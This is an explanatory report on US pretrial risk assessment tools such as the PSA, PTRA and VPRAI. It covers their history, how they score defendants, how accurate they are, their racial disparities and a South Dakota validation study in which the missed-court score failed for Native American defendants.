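# Pretrial risk assessment tools in the United States: design, accuracy, disparate effects and court attendance

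## How release before trial is decided in the United States

A pretrial risk assessment tool is a fixed formula that turns facts about an arrested person, mostly age and court history, into a score. The score estimates how likely that person is to miss court or be arrested again if a judge releases them while the case is open. MDRC's *Balancing Promise and Caution in Pretrial Risk Assessments* describes the aim as matching any restriction on a defendant's liberty to the risk that person poses. Courts use the scores in the first hours or days after an arrest, when the law presumes the person innocent.

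County and city jails record about 10.6 million admissions a year and hold about 725,000 people on an average day, according to figures cited in *The Prevalence of Local Criminal Justice Practices* (Lattimore, Tueller and colleagues). A large share of those people are awaiting trial. *Navigating Bail Reform in America* (Petis, 2024) gives the share by state from the 2019 jail census, including 73.7 percent in Alabama and 50.2 percent in Wisconsin.

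### From booking to the first hearing

Kentucky is a convenient example because one state agency provides pretrial services in all 120 counties. *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) describes the steps. Suppose police arrest a man for burglary and book him into a county jail. A pretrial services specialist enters the police citation into the state's case system and interviews him. A risk assessment specialist then checks his criminal record and completes the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool that draws on age, current charge, and criminal and court history, and doesn't require answers from the defendant.

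If the man had been charged with a non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanor and had a low or moderate score, staff could have released him that night without asking a judge, under authority from the Kentucky Supreme Court. Because burglary is a felony, staff must telephone a judge within 24 hours of booking. The judge receives the citation with the officer's account, a pretrial report with the scores and a recommendation, the man's Kentucky court history and any record from other states. If staff can't reach a judge in time, they log the attempts and try again at the next opportunity. When he comes to court, a specialist is available to tell the judge his scores and whether he has other cases pending.

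In most places, judges make the decision at the first appearance, a hearing where they tell defendants the charges and their rights and usually set the terms of release. *Pretrial Information Briefing* (Petis, 2026) counts 26 states with a specific time limit for holding this hearing; the others require only that it happen without unnecessary delay, or set a similarly flexible standard. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Scan of Pretrial Practices* (2019) surveyed 91 jurisdictions and found that almost 40 percent of the thinly populated ones could not hold the hearing within 24 hours. Defense lawyers attended in only 45 percent of counties. When no defense lawyer attends, the judge may have little to go on besides the police account, a criminal record and the risk assessment score.

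### What the judge can order

The least restrictive order is release on recognizance, which frees the defendant on a promise to return to court. With an unsecured bond, the defendant also promises to pay a set sum if they miss a court date, but pays nothing up front. A secured bond, which includes cash bail, requires money or property before release, and the court returns it at the end of the case if the defendant has met the conditions.

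Defendants who cannot afford bail may turn to a commercial bondsman, who guarantees the bond for a fee of 10 to 15 percent. On a $5,000 bond, the fee is $500 to $750, and the family does not get it back even if the defendant attends every hearing. Petis (2026) counts five states that prohibit commercial bonds and three, including Illinois, that have ended cash bail.

Judges can also attach conditions that involve no bail money, such as regular check-ins, a curfew, drug tests or an ankle monitor. A pretrial services agency supervises the defendant. In Florida, 33 such programs reported serving 67,796 defendants in 2024, according to OPPAGA's *County Pretrial Release Programs* (2025). Nearly half the states and the District of Columbia direct courts to impose the least restrictive conditions that will suffice, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

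Preventive detention means holding a defendant with no chance to post bail. States differ widely in when they allow it. Wyoming allows it only for capital offenses. Wisconsin allows it for intentional murder, sex offenses and some repeat violent offenses, if there is clear and convincing evidence that the defendant committed the crime and no conditions of release would keep others safe. A judge can also keep a defendant in jail without ordering detention, by setting a bond the defendant cannot pay. Darcy's chart of the Kentucky process labels this outcome "Unable to post".

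In choosing among these options, judges may consider only two outcomes, court attendance and public safety, according to *Pretrial Assessment Tools* (2023). This research summary comes from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the group that helps courts adopt the PSA. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1966 treated bail as a way of getting defendants to court, and the Bail Reform Act of 1984 added danger to the community as a consideration. The Supreme Court upheld the 1984 Act in *United States v. Salerno* (1987). By the mid-2000s, at least 44 states and the District of Columbia also had laws that let judges consider community safety when setting bail, according to the Brennan Center.

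The two-outcome rule is slightly oversimplified. According to Petis's state tables, Wisconsin and Wyoming also list preventing obstruction of justice, such as witness intimidation, as a purpose of bail. The PSA has no score for that.

The tools use recorded events as proxies for the two concerns, flight and danger. Failure to appear (FTA) is a missed court date, whatever the reason, so oversleeping counts the same as leaving the state. New criminal activity (NCA) is a new arrest or charge while the first case is pending. Some tools score violent activity separately.

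### From the Manhattan Bail Project to the PSA

The idea of scoring defendants grew out of a conversation in 1960, when a New York City jail official told Louis Schweitzer, a chemical engineer turned philanthropist, that thousands of people were being held in overcrowded cells on minor charges because they could not pay a bondsman. According to the Vera Institute of Justice's *Status Report* (1991), the staff Schweitzer hired found that judges already had the power to release people on their own recognizance but used it in less than one percent of cases.

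The Manhattan Bail Project began in 1961. Staff interviewed defendants and added or deducted points for ties to the area, employment, education and prior record. They used the total to judge who would return to court without bail, and many did return. From 1964 the city's probation department continued the method, and its officers gave judges ratings of newly arrested people, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency. By the early 1970s more than 100 jurisdictions had adapted the approach, by the Vera Institute of Justice's own count.

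New York still scores defendants, but a higher score means lower risk, the reverse of the PSA. Everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for each risk factor. In the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's figures for its updated scale, 97.7 percent of people with 25 points attended court, compared with 36.1 percent of those with three points or fewer.

Kentucky adopted the Manhattan scale statewide. In 1976 the state abolished commercial bail bonding and set up an agency to interview and score defendants instead. It kept money bail, which a bail analyst quoted in The Marshall Project's *Kentucky's Protracted Struggle to Get Rid of Bail* (2015) saw as the limit of the reform. Officials adjusted the scale over the years on the advice of pretrial officers, jailers, clerks and judges, but Kentucky Pretrial Services' *Pretrial Reform in Kentucky* (2013) acknowledges that for more than three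 decades nobody checked it against defendants' later behavior. The first check came in 2009, when the JFA Institute, a research organization, found a strong association between the risk levels and both missed court dates and new arrests. Its suggestions led to a revised list of 12 questions.

In 2011, Kentucky's legislature tied pretrial release decisions to risk scores. House Bill 463 directed judges to release low-risk defendants on recognizance or an unsecured bond, and moderate-risk defendants on the same terms, with optional supervision. Judges could depart from this if they found that a defendant was a flight risk or a danger to others. The law worked much like what courts now call a decision-making framework, a local table that converts scores into a recommended release decision or set of conditions.

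That same year the Arnold Foundation, a philanthropy now called Arnold Ventures, came to Kentucky to find out how little information a tool needed. The ABA Journal reported that questions about employment history and personal references did not predict how defendants behaved on release. The resulting tool, the PSA, uses nine factors from administrative records. Judges in all 120 counties began using it on 1 July 2013. The Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) explains that dropping the interview allowed staff to score every defendant, including those who refused to talk or gave answers that nobody could verify.

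A tool that runs on existing records costs little to copy, which probably helped it spread. Legislatures were also moving toward risk assessment, and 29 states enacted 58 laws on it between 2012 and 2018, according to *Pretrial Release* (Widgery, 2018). *Implementing the PSA*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, now lists four whole states (Kentucky, Arizona, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere as users. Of those 148, 93 started in 2021 or later, the newest in 2026. The list gives no end dates, so some places may have stopped using the tool.

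### How many places use a tool

Estimates of how widely pretrial risk assessment tools are used vary greatly, partly because they count different things. The Pretrial Justice Institute's 2017 estimate, which *Public safety assessment* cites, was about 25 percent of jurisdictions. Its 2019 scan put the share at two-thirds of counties. The difference is weak evidence of growth, because the scan covered only 91 places and its organizers chose some of them for convenience.

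The most careful national figure comes from Lattimore and colleagues, who wrote to sheriffs, prosecutors, court clerks and police chiefs in 428 counties in spring 2019. The counties were chosen to represent all those with at least 25,000 people, and officials in 302 of them replied. After national weighting, 48 percent of counties had a pretrial risk assessment in place and another 8 percent were planning or introducing one. Among counties with more than 500,000 people, 72 percent had a tool or were working on one, compared with 49 percent of those with fewer than 100,000. The survey method tends to overcount, because a county counted as having a tool if just one official said it did, although 17 percent of answers were "don't know".

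Around 2019, two activist groups critical of risk assessment tools compiled a database called Mapping Pretrial Injustice. The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* reports from this database that about one-third of US counties used a tool. According to the database's own *National Tools*, over 60 percent of the population lived in places that used one. These figures can both be right because large counties adopt tools more often and there are many small counties.

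These figures all predate most of the places on the current PSA list, so use has probably grown since. In the newest count, a January 2026 comparison of state bail laws, Petis listed Hawaii and 23 other states as using pretrial risk assessment. Federal courts have a separate tool, the Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA), which federal pretrial officers complete before recommending release or detention.

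Courts use risk assessment tools for different decisions. Half the counties in the 2019 scan used theirs to set money bond, and nearly three in four used them to decide between release and detention. The Pretrial Justice Institute regarded both uses as misuse.

### Pretrial tools, sentencing tools and COMPAS

Prisons, probation departments and parole boards also use risk scores, which developers build in much the same way, by searching old records for facts associated with a later event. Pretrial tools, however, score people whose cases are undecided, and their predictions cover only the time until the case ends. There is little reason for a sentencing or parole tool to predict missed court dates, because the people it scores have already been convicted. According to The Appeal's *Risk Assessment Explained*, a pretrial officer fills in the tool in a bail case, while a prison social worker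 might do so in a parole case.

Mapping Pretrial Injustice found that some counties made pretrial release decisions with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, which its developers designed for people who have already been convicted.

COMPAS is a commercial set of risk scores sold for several purposes. The same database lists at least 11 counties, with a combined 4.3 million residents, that used it before trial. Its use in Broward County, Florida, began the public dispute over whether risk scores are fair, and people now apply the terms of that dispute to every tool of this kind. The arithmetic of the argument also applies to the PSA and the PTRA, but the error rates measured in Broward do not.

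### Measuring a prediction

In this invented example, a judge releases 100 defendants, each of whom a tool has labelled high or low risk for missing court.

| | Missed court | Attended every date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Labelled low risk | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, here 20 in 100, or 20 percent.

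A false positive is a person labelled high risk who attended court. Of the 80 people who attended, 20 were labelled high risk, so the false positive rate is 25 percent. A false negative is a person labelled low risk who missed court. Of the 20 people who missed court, 10 were labelled low risk, so the false negative rate is 50 percent.

Positive predictive value is the share of people labelled high risk who missed court. Here it is 33 percent, because 10 of the 30 people labelled high risk missed court. The other 20 were wrongly flagged. They make up a quarter of those who attended but two-thirds of those labelled high risk, so the tool can look tolerable by the first measure and poor by the second. Much of the later argument over fairness is about which measure matters more.

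Counting correct labels is a bad way to grade such a tool. This one labels 70 people correctly (the 10 high-risk defendants who missed court and the 60 low-risk defendants who attended), but a useless tool that called everybody low risk would label 80 correctly. Researchers therefore tend to report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome, in this case missing court, scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

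The table is small enough to calculate the AUC by hand. Pairing each of the 20 people who missed court with each of the 80 who attended gives 1,600 pairs. In 600 of them (10 × 60), the person who missed court has the higher label. In 200 (10 × 20), the person who attended does. The other 800 are ties, which each count as half, so the AUC is (600 + 400) / 1,600, or 0.625. The AUC measures only how well the scores rank people, so it would stay the same if every score doubled.

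A tool is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate in every group. If the 100 defendants were a mix of Black and white people, calibration would require that one in three high-risk defendants and one in seven low-risk defendants missed court among both Black and white defendants.

Real tools usually have more than two levels. The PSA's scale for missing court runs from one to six, and the Arnold Foundation published the results for 56,866 people whom Kentucky jails booked and released in the second half of 2013. At a score of one, 6 percent missed court. The rate rose through 8, 11, 17 and 23 percent to 30 percent at a score of six, so seven in ten released defendants with the worst score still came to court. The foundation paid for the tool and had an interest in presenting it well, but these are simple counts, and they show that the scale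 sorts people in the right order.

Counts like these leave out everyone who stayed in jail, about 30 percent of Kentucky defendants at the time. Outcomes are known only for the people a judge released, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If judges detained the defendants who worried them most, for reasons the score did not capture, the true rate of missed court at a score of six would be higher than 30 percent, and data on released defendants alone could not show how much higher.

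## How a tool turns a defendant's record into a score

To use a pretrial risk assessment tool, staff look up a few facts about the defendant, add up the points assigned to each, and match the total to one of five or six risk levels. Researchers chose the facts and set the points years earlier, using statistical analysis.

### How researchers build a points scale

Christopher Lowenkamp and Jay Whetzel, of the office that administers the federal courts, gave an unusually clear account of how the federal PTRA was built in *Assessing Pretrial Risk in the Federal Courts*, a 2009 special issue of the office's journal, *Federal Probation*. They started with all 565,178 defendants who entered the federal system in fiscal years 2001 to 2007. They removed the 335,248 who stayed in detention and those with missing data, which left about 200,000.

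The PTRA's points therefore come from the minority of defendants whom judges released, so the selective labels problem affects how the tool was built as well as how researchers test it. Federal Probation's *Special Issue on Advancing Evidence-Based Decision Making in Pretrial Services* (2024) reports that among later federal defendants, from 2016 to 2022, the average PTRA score was 8.75 for those detained and 6.13 for those released. But the two groups' scores overlapped by about 60 percent, and judges released some people and detained others at nearly every score, which reduces the concern slightly but does not remove it.

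Next, the researchers chose what to predict. One outcome was a missed court date or a new arrest. A broader version also included technical violations, meaning breaches of release conditions that led the court to revoke bond.

They then looked for predictors among more than 70 pieces of information about each defendant, using logistic regression. This method fits a formula of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

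Here p is the probability of failure, and each x is 1 if a given fact is true of the defendant and 0 if it isn't. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of failure. Each coefficient b is how much one fact shifts the logarithm of the odds when the other facts stay the same. A coefficient of 0.69, for example, doubles the odds, so a defendant with odds of 1 to 9 (a 10 percent chance of failure) would move to 2 to 9 (18 percent).

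Developers usually turn the coefficients into small whole numbers. Suppose three facts have coefficients of 0.36, 0.69 and 1.15. Dividing each by the smallest gives 1, 1.9 and 3.2, which round to 1, 2 and 3 points. The weights in Virginia's tool, the VPRAI, reflect each factor's effect on the odds, according to the state's manual, *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI)* (Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, 2021).

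The PTRA's developers used a cruder method. Cohen, Lowenkamp and Hicks explain in *Revalidating the Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (PTRA)* that the developers used regression to select the items but set the points by comparing failure rates one item at a time. Among people with no felony convictions, 6 percent missed court or had a new arrest. The rate was 11 percent for those with one to four convictions and 16 percent for those with five or more, so the three groups get 0, 1 and 2 points.

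Rounding makes some of these weights look odd. A pending case adds one point, and defendants with one failed at twice the rate of those without (12 percent versus 6). Being 26 or younger adds two points, although that group also failed at about twice the rate of defendants 47 or older (9 percent versus 4).

The developers built the scale on half the sample and tested it on the other half to check that the points did not just fit chance patterns in the data. The AUC for predicting a missed court date or a new arrest was 0.694 in the first half and 0.690 in the second.

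Finally, the developers divided the totals into five categories: 0–4, 5–6, 7–8, 9–10, and 11 or more. They chose the cutoffs by looking at the failure rates and then checking the fit. The cutoff between the two highest categories separates scores of 10 and 11, although defendants with those scores had statistically indistinguishable rates of any failure in the 2016 to 2022 data.

The PSA's developers used a broader sample of about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, including every federal district. They checked the result on another 500,000 cases from a different mix of places, according to *The Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR). Even a tool developed on a large sample may not suit a particular county. A 2019 report from the Public Policy Institute of California, which appears in the Ohio Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Pretrial and Risk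 Assessment Tool List* (2017), urges local testing, partly because many tools' development samples did not include Latinos and Asian Americans.

Later testing can also change a tool. Virginia's originally had nine factors, including outstanding warrants. According to Stanford Law School's *VPRAI Factsheet* (2019), a 2007 study found that warrants did not significantly predict failure and that the other eight factors worked slightly better without them. The state then dropped warrants from the tool.

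### The PSA's nine factors and their points

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses one set of facts about a defendant to produce a score for failure to appear (FTA), a score for new criminal activity (NCA) and a yes-or-no flag for new violent activity. The paper *Public safety assessment* lists the official points.

| Factor | FTA points | NCA points | Violence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | – | 2 if 22 or younger | – |
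| Current violent offense | – | – | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Prior felony conviction | 1* | 1 | 1* |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two; 2 for three or more | 1 for one or two; 2 for three or more |
| Missed court in past two years | 2 for once; 4 for twice or more | 1 for once; 2 for twice or more | – |
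| Missed court more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

*Someone with both kinds of conviction gets only one point on this scale.

A second table converts the FTA and NCA points into scores from one to six.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTA points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7 |
| NCA points | 0 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–13 |

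Four or more violence points produce the flag.

The current charge affects only the violence flag, so two people with the same age and history get the same FTA and NCA scores even if one is charged with shoplifting and the other with murder. A person with no convictions and no pending case cannot be flagged, whatever the charge, because a violent charge and youth together add only three points. A pending charge adds three points on the NCA scale, more than any other single fact, although no court has yet decided whether the person is guilty of it.

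Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) directs staff to use only adult history when answering the questions. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to score the tool by hand or to combine its three results into one. It also requires every report to show the answers behind the scores, so a defense lawyer who knows how many points each answer carries can check the result.

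### Scoring one defendant

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for an assault that counts as violent. He has an open shoplifting case and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, for which a court fined him. He has never missed a hearing or received a jail sentence.

For FTA, the pending case and the conviction add one point each, and the total of two converts to a score of three. For NCA, he gets two points for his age, three for the pending case and one for the conviction, and the total of six converts to a score of four. On the violence scale, the assault adds two points and the pending case and conviction add one each, for a total of four, which is the minimum for the flag.

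If he had missed one hearing last year, his FTA points would rise from two to four and his FTA score from three to four. His NCA points would rise from six to seven and his NCA score from four to five. The flag would not change, because missed hearings add no violence points. The table shows this change and several others, each starting from the original facts.

| | FTA score | NCA score | Violence flag |
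|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Missed one hearing last year | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Missed two hearings last year | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Missed one hearing three years ago | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Shoplifting case dismissed before the arrest | 2 | 3 | No |
| Aged 23 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

In the Kentucky figures from 2013, 11 percent of released defendants with an FTA score of three missed court, compared with 17 percent of those with a score of four. The missed hearing therefore moves him into a group that misses court somewhat more often. The dismissed shoplifting case makes a bigger difference because it lowers both scores and removes the flag.

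### What other tools count

The PSA uses only records, while the PTRA, Virginia's tool and Ohio's tool also use facts about a defendant's life that a criminal record seldom contains. This comparison draws on the Virginia manual and a list of inputs from the R Street Institute (2023).

| | PSA | PTRA | Virginia | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs information beyond records | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
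| Age | At current arrest | At interview | No | At first arrest |
| Current charge | Violent or not | Type and class | Felony drug, theft or fraud | No |
| Pending charges | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Past convictions or jail | Both | Felony convictions | Convictions | Jail terms |
| Missed court | Yes | Yes | Two or more times | Warrants in past two years |
| Drug use | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, two items |
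| Work | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Residence | No | Own or rent | No | Stability |

The PTRA also includes education and citizenship. Virginia's tool adds two points if the defendant was already under supervision, such as probation. The University of Cincinnati developed Ohio's tool, and Indiana uses a version of it, according to the National Center for State Courts' *About Risk Assessment*.

In Virginia, the investigation behind each score must include an interview with the defendant. If the defendant declines, the officer records the refusal and doesn't complete the assessment. For the drug item, officers must judge whether the defendant has a history of "persistent use and chronic abuse", and the evidence can include past drug treatment. Alcohol and marijuana do not count. Little research has examined whether different officers would score the same defendant the same way, according to a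 2024 article in Federal Probation.

Which defendants look risky depends on which items a tool counts. Suppose the man in the example has a job and no history of drug abuse. Virginia's tool would add two points for the pending case, two for the conviction and none for the assault. His four points would put him at level two of six. One missed hearing would not change his score, because the tool adds points only for two or more. Losing his job would move him to level three.

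It isn't clear that the personal questions add much accuracy. In the 2024 issue of Federal Probation, Sara Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp tested possible replacements for the PTRA. One version used 32 factors to produce separate scores for missed court appearances, dangerous offenses and other offenses, with AUCs of 0.68, 0.74 and 0.71. A much shorter version predicted all three outcomes equally well. It dropped the PTRA's questions about work and drug problems but kept those about education and residence, and most of its new items concerned criminal history. The comparison shows that a longer questionnaire doesn't necessarily predict better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the two questions.

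### From scores to a recommendation

A score is an estimate and does not specify what a judge should order. Most courts that use the PSA link scores to recommendations through a decision-making framework, which APPR now calls a release conditions matrix. APPR's *How the PSA Works* requires each local system to write one before it starts using the tool. Officials typically assign each combination of FTA and NCA scores a recommendation, such as release with text reminders or regular check-ins. They may also add rules for the violence flag or for certain charges.

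The scoring is the same everywhere, but the framework is not. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe a framework as a combination of the scores with local policy, values, state law and resources. The framework they studied, in Dane County, Wisconsin, had four levels of recommendation:

- a signature bond, which is an unsecured bond
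- cash bail of $500 or less
- cash bail between $501 and $2,500
- cash bail above $2,500

An APPR illustration posted by Fresno County, California, pairs an FTA score of five and an NCA score of six with release under pretrial services. As a best practice, APPR advises that a matrix should never recommend detention or money bail. Dane County's framework did recommend money bail, so the same scores could lead to a demand for cash there and supervised release elsewhere.

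Resources can produce the same kind of split between counties. A county with a large pretrial agency can recommend weekly check-ins for the 22-year-old in the example, while a county without one has nobody to run them. Neither county has made a statistical error, because a regression can estimate how often people fail but not how much failure a community should accept in exchange for releasing more of them.

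The charge often affects the recommendation, even where it barely affected the score. Virginia's framework, the Praxis, covers five groups of charges, from non-violent misdemeanors to violent felonies and firearm offenses, but not murder or manslaughter. Federal officers have more freedom. U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Risk Assessment* tells them to combine the PTRA with a full investigation and their own judgment when they recommend release or detention. In all these systems, the judge can depart from the recommendation.

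### What "high risk" means in numbers

The PSA reports numbers, and labels such as "high risk" usually come from outside the tool. Kentucky requires risk levels, so it uses a version that adds low, moderate and high labels, according to Stanford Law School (2019).

Failure rates for defendants with such labels are often lower than the labels suggest. These percentages, which Federal Probation reported in 2024, are for 114,827 federal defendants released in cases from fiscal years 2016 to 2022.

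| PTRA category | Missed court or absconded | Any new arrest | New violent arrest | Release revoked | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (lowest) | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| II | 1.1 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 12.4 |
| III | 2.2 | 10.2 | 2.0 | 14.4 | 21.6 |
| IV | 3.3 | 14.9 | 2.9 | 20.8 | 30.9 |
| V (highest) | 4.2 | 17.4 | 3.6 | 25.0 | 36.6 |

Defendants in the highest category missed court about 12 times as often as those in the lowest, but roughly 96 percent of defendants in the highest category did not miss court, and a similar share had no new arrest for violence. Much of the 36.6 percent comes from revocations, which can follow a breach of release conditions without any new crime.

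The PSA's violence flag has the same problem, because most people who receive it are not arrested for a new violent offense before their case ends. According to APPR, between 4 and 11 percent of people with the flag in the data behind the tool had a new violent arrest, compared with 1 to 3 percent of those without it.

The same label also means different levels of risk in different places. About 4 percent of federal defendants in the top PTRA category missed court, compared with 30 percent of Kentucky defendants with the top FTA score in 2013. A judge who hears only "high risk" could therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance of a missed court date by a factor of about seven. These figures do not show which tool is better, because federal and state courts handle different cases and supervise people differently.

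Federal law requires judges to "reasonably assure" court attendance and public safety. When Lowenkamp and Whetzel introduced the PTRA, they asked whether that meant odds of success of 49 to 1 or 4 to 1. Those were the odds for the lowest and highest risk categories in their data, with missed court dates and new arrests counted as failures. They thought judges should take more chances because the defendants had not been convicted, a view about liberty that can't be settled by measuring a tool's AUC.

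### How criminal history can carry racial differences

None of these four tools uses race as an input. Scores can still differ by race because most of the points come from criminal history, which depends on what police and prosecutors did as well as on the defendant's conduct.

Suppose two 22-year-old men, one Black and one white, each have one misdemeanor conviction. One evening, both carry a small amount of an illegal drug. Police patrol the Black man's street more heavily, stop him and charge him with possession. Nobody stops the white man. A month later, police arrest both men for the same violent assault. On the PSA, the white man scores two for FTA and three for NCA, with no violence flag. The Black man's pending charge raises his scores to three and four and adds the flag, even though both men did the same things and staff filled in both forms correctly.

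One event can add points more than once. A felony conviction for robbery that led to prison adds one NCA point as a felony, one as a violent offense and two for the sentence. Those four points alone raise the score from one to three. In Virginia, a conviction adds two points, and probation for it adds another two while it lasts. If police stop one group more often, or prosecutors are less willing to drop cases against its members, each extra conviction can add points under several items.

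Charging decisions also affect the score. In Virginia, a felony drug, theft or fraud charge adds three points, the largest weight on that scale. Someone with one old conviction and no other points is placed at level one if charged with misdemeanor theft, but at level three if charged with felony theft.

It is harder to establish how much of the racial gap in scores comes from unequal enforcement. Federal Probation's 2024 issue cites research on police stops, arrests and prosecution to support the concern that records reflect harsher treatment of Black people than of similar white people. Some of the gap may also reflect real differences in offending, and a count of convictions cannot separate the two causes. Checking scores against new arrests does not fully solve the problem, because those arrests also depend on policing.

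Developers can reduce the effect by choosing which parts of a record to count. An early federal model used prior arrests, while the PTRA counts felony convictions, which at least require a plea or a finding of guilt. Virginia tells officers to ignore marijuana misdemeanor convictions that are due for automatic expungement, along with missed hearings in those cases. Ohio's use of age at first arrest increases the effect, since an early arrest can affect a person's score for life.

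A tool could also ignore old convictions. The PSA separates recent missed hearings from older ones, but its conviction and incarceration items have no time limit. A 45-year-old who served a jail sentence for a felony theft at 20 still gets three NCA points and a score of three. If staff looked back only five years, he would get no points and a score of one.

In 2023, DeMichele and colleagues tested the effect of counting only the last five years of a defendant's criminal history instead of all of it. The NCA scale predicted new arrests equally well either way, but the five-year history put substantially fewer Black people in the high-risk group. This fits earlier research, which found that people who stay out of trouble for five to seven years are no more likely to be arrested than people with no record. The study covered only one scale, and the 2024 Federal Probation article that summarizes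 it calls for repeating it with different tools and in different places. If the result holds, courts could use a shorter history to remove part of the racial difference in scores without making predictions less accurate.

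## How accurately the scores predict for different racial groups

Scores can predict equally well for two racial groups even when one group has higher scores on average. Researchers check this with validation studies, in which they compare the scores of people whom judges released with court and jail records of missed court dates and new arrests, first for everyone and then for each group. Most published studies concern the PSA. Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, counted at least a dozen before their own.

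### Three tests and what each can miss

Researchers usually start by calculating a separate AUC for each group. Many studies grade the result on a common scale: below 0.55 is poor, 0.55 to 0.63 fair, 0.64 to 0.70 good, and 0.71 or more excellent. These labels are generous. If we compare a random defendant who had the predicted outcome with a random one who did not, a tool with a "good" AUC of 0.65 still ranks the two in the wrong order about one time in three, counting ties as half.

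A score can have the same AUC in two groups but correspond to a different risk in each. In the invented example from the first section, 10 of 30 people labelled high risk missed court, as did 10 of 70 labelled low risk, and the AUC was 0.625. Suppose a second group has the same number of people with each label who attended, but twice as many who missed court, 20 labelled high risk and 20 labelled low risk. Its AUC is also 0.625, but 50 percent of the people labelled high risk missed court, compared with 33 percent in the first group. If nearly everyone in a group has the same score, the AUC will be low even when that score matches the group's risk exactly.

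A calibration test compares the outcome rates of different racial groups at each score. It is the most direct check on what a score means, but it divides the sample into many small subsets, so some differences will be due to chance.

A regression uses all the cells at once. It fits the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G)

where p is the probability of failure, S is the score, and G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other. If b₃ is not zero, the score has a different slope in the two groups, meaning that an extra point adds more risk in one than in the other. If b₃ is zero but b₂ is not, the slopes match but the intercepts differ, and one group fails more often at every score. Researchers call either result differential prediction, or predictive bias. Lawson et al. (2024) distinguish this kind of bias, which concerns how a score functions, from disparate impact,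 which concerns the unequal effects of using it.

The regression also assumes that each point changes the log odds by the same amount, which may be false. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, a fitted curve predicted a new-arrest rate of about 43 percent for white defendants with the top score, but the actual rate was 31 percent. None of the three tests measures the false positive rate, which was the main issue in the dispute over COMPAS.

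### A missed-court score that failed for Native American defendants

The worst result for the PSA so far comes from Pennington County, South Dakota, where Native Americans are about 10 percent of the population and half of the jail population. Zottola and colleagues studied 4,570 cases from June 2018 to December 2021 in which the defendant was released on recognizance. The defendant was Native American in 2,876 of these cases and white in 1,454.

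The failure to appear (FTA) scale had an AUC of 0.64 for white defendants and 0.48 for Native American defendants, the latter slightly worse than guessing. The new criminal activity (NCA) scale had an AUC of 0.65 for white defendants and 0.61 for Native American defendants. Both gaps were statistically significant.

| Score | Missed court, Native American | Missed court, white | New arrest, Native American | New arrest, white |
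|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7 | 15.8 | 17.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 44.0 | 18.0 | 28.6 | 22.7 |
| 3 | 39.5 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 28.9 |
| 4 | 37.9 | 32.7 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| 5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 48.2 | 50.2 |
| 6 | 40.3 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 42.8 |

(The missed-court columns use the FTA score and the new-arrest columns use the NCA score.)

Among white defendants, the missed-court rate tripled from the lowest FTA score to the highest. Among Native American defendants, those with the lowest score missed court most often. In the regression, the coefficient on the score was 0.31, and the coefficient on the interaction between the score and being Native American was −0.37. The slope for Native American defendants was the sum of the two, −0.06, so each extra point was associated with slightly lower odds of missing court.

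The way the county recorded failures gives good reason to doubt that the FTA scale really ran backwards. Staff recorded only the first failure in each case, so a case could count as a missed court date or a new arrest but never both. About half of the Native American defendants with an NCA score of six had a new arrest recorded, so at most half could be recorded as missing court. At an NCA score of one, up to 83 percent could. The two scales share several factors, so people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, and the recording rule would lower the recorded missed-court rate most among defendants with high FTA scores. The effect would be stronger for Native American defendants, because 83 percent of their cases had a recorded failure of either kind, compared with 59 percent of white defendants' cases.

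This could explain much of the backward slope, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much. The report's summary is also hard to reconcile with the rule. According to the summary, about two-thirds of people avoided both outcomes, but if the outcomes are mutually exclusive, the counts imply that only about a quarter did.

Zottola and colleagues advised the county not to use failure-to-appear scores to set release conditions, and to use them, if at all, only to offer voluntary help getting to court. That advice is sensible even if the problem lies in the records, because the county has no evidence that the score works for most of the people it is used on.

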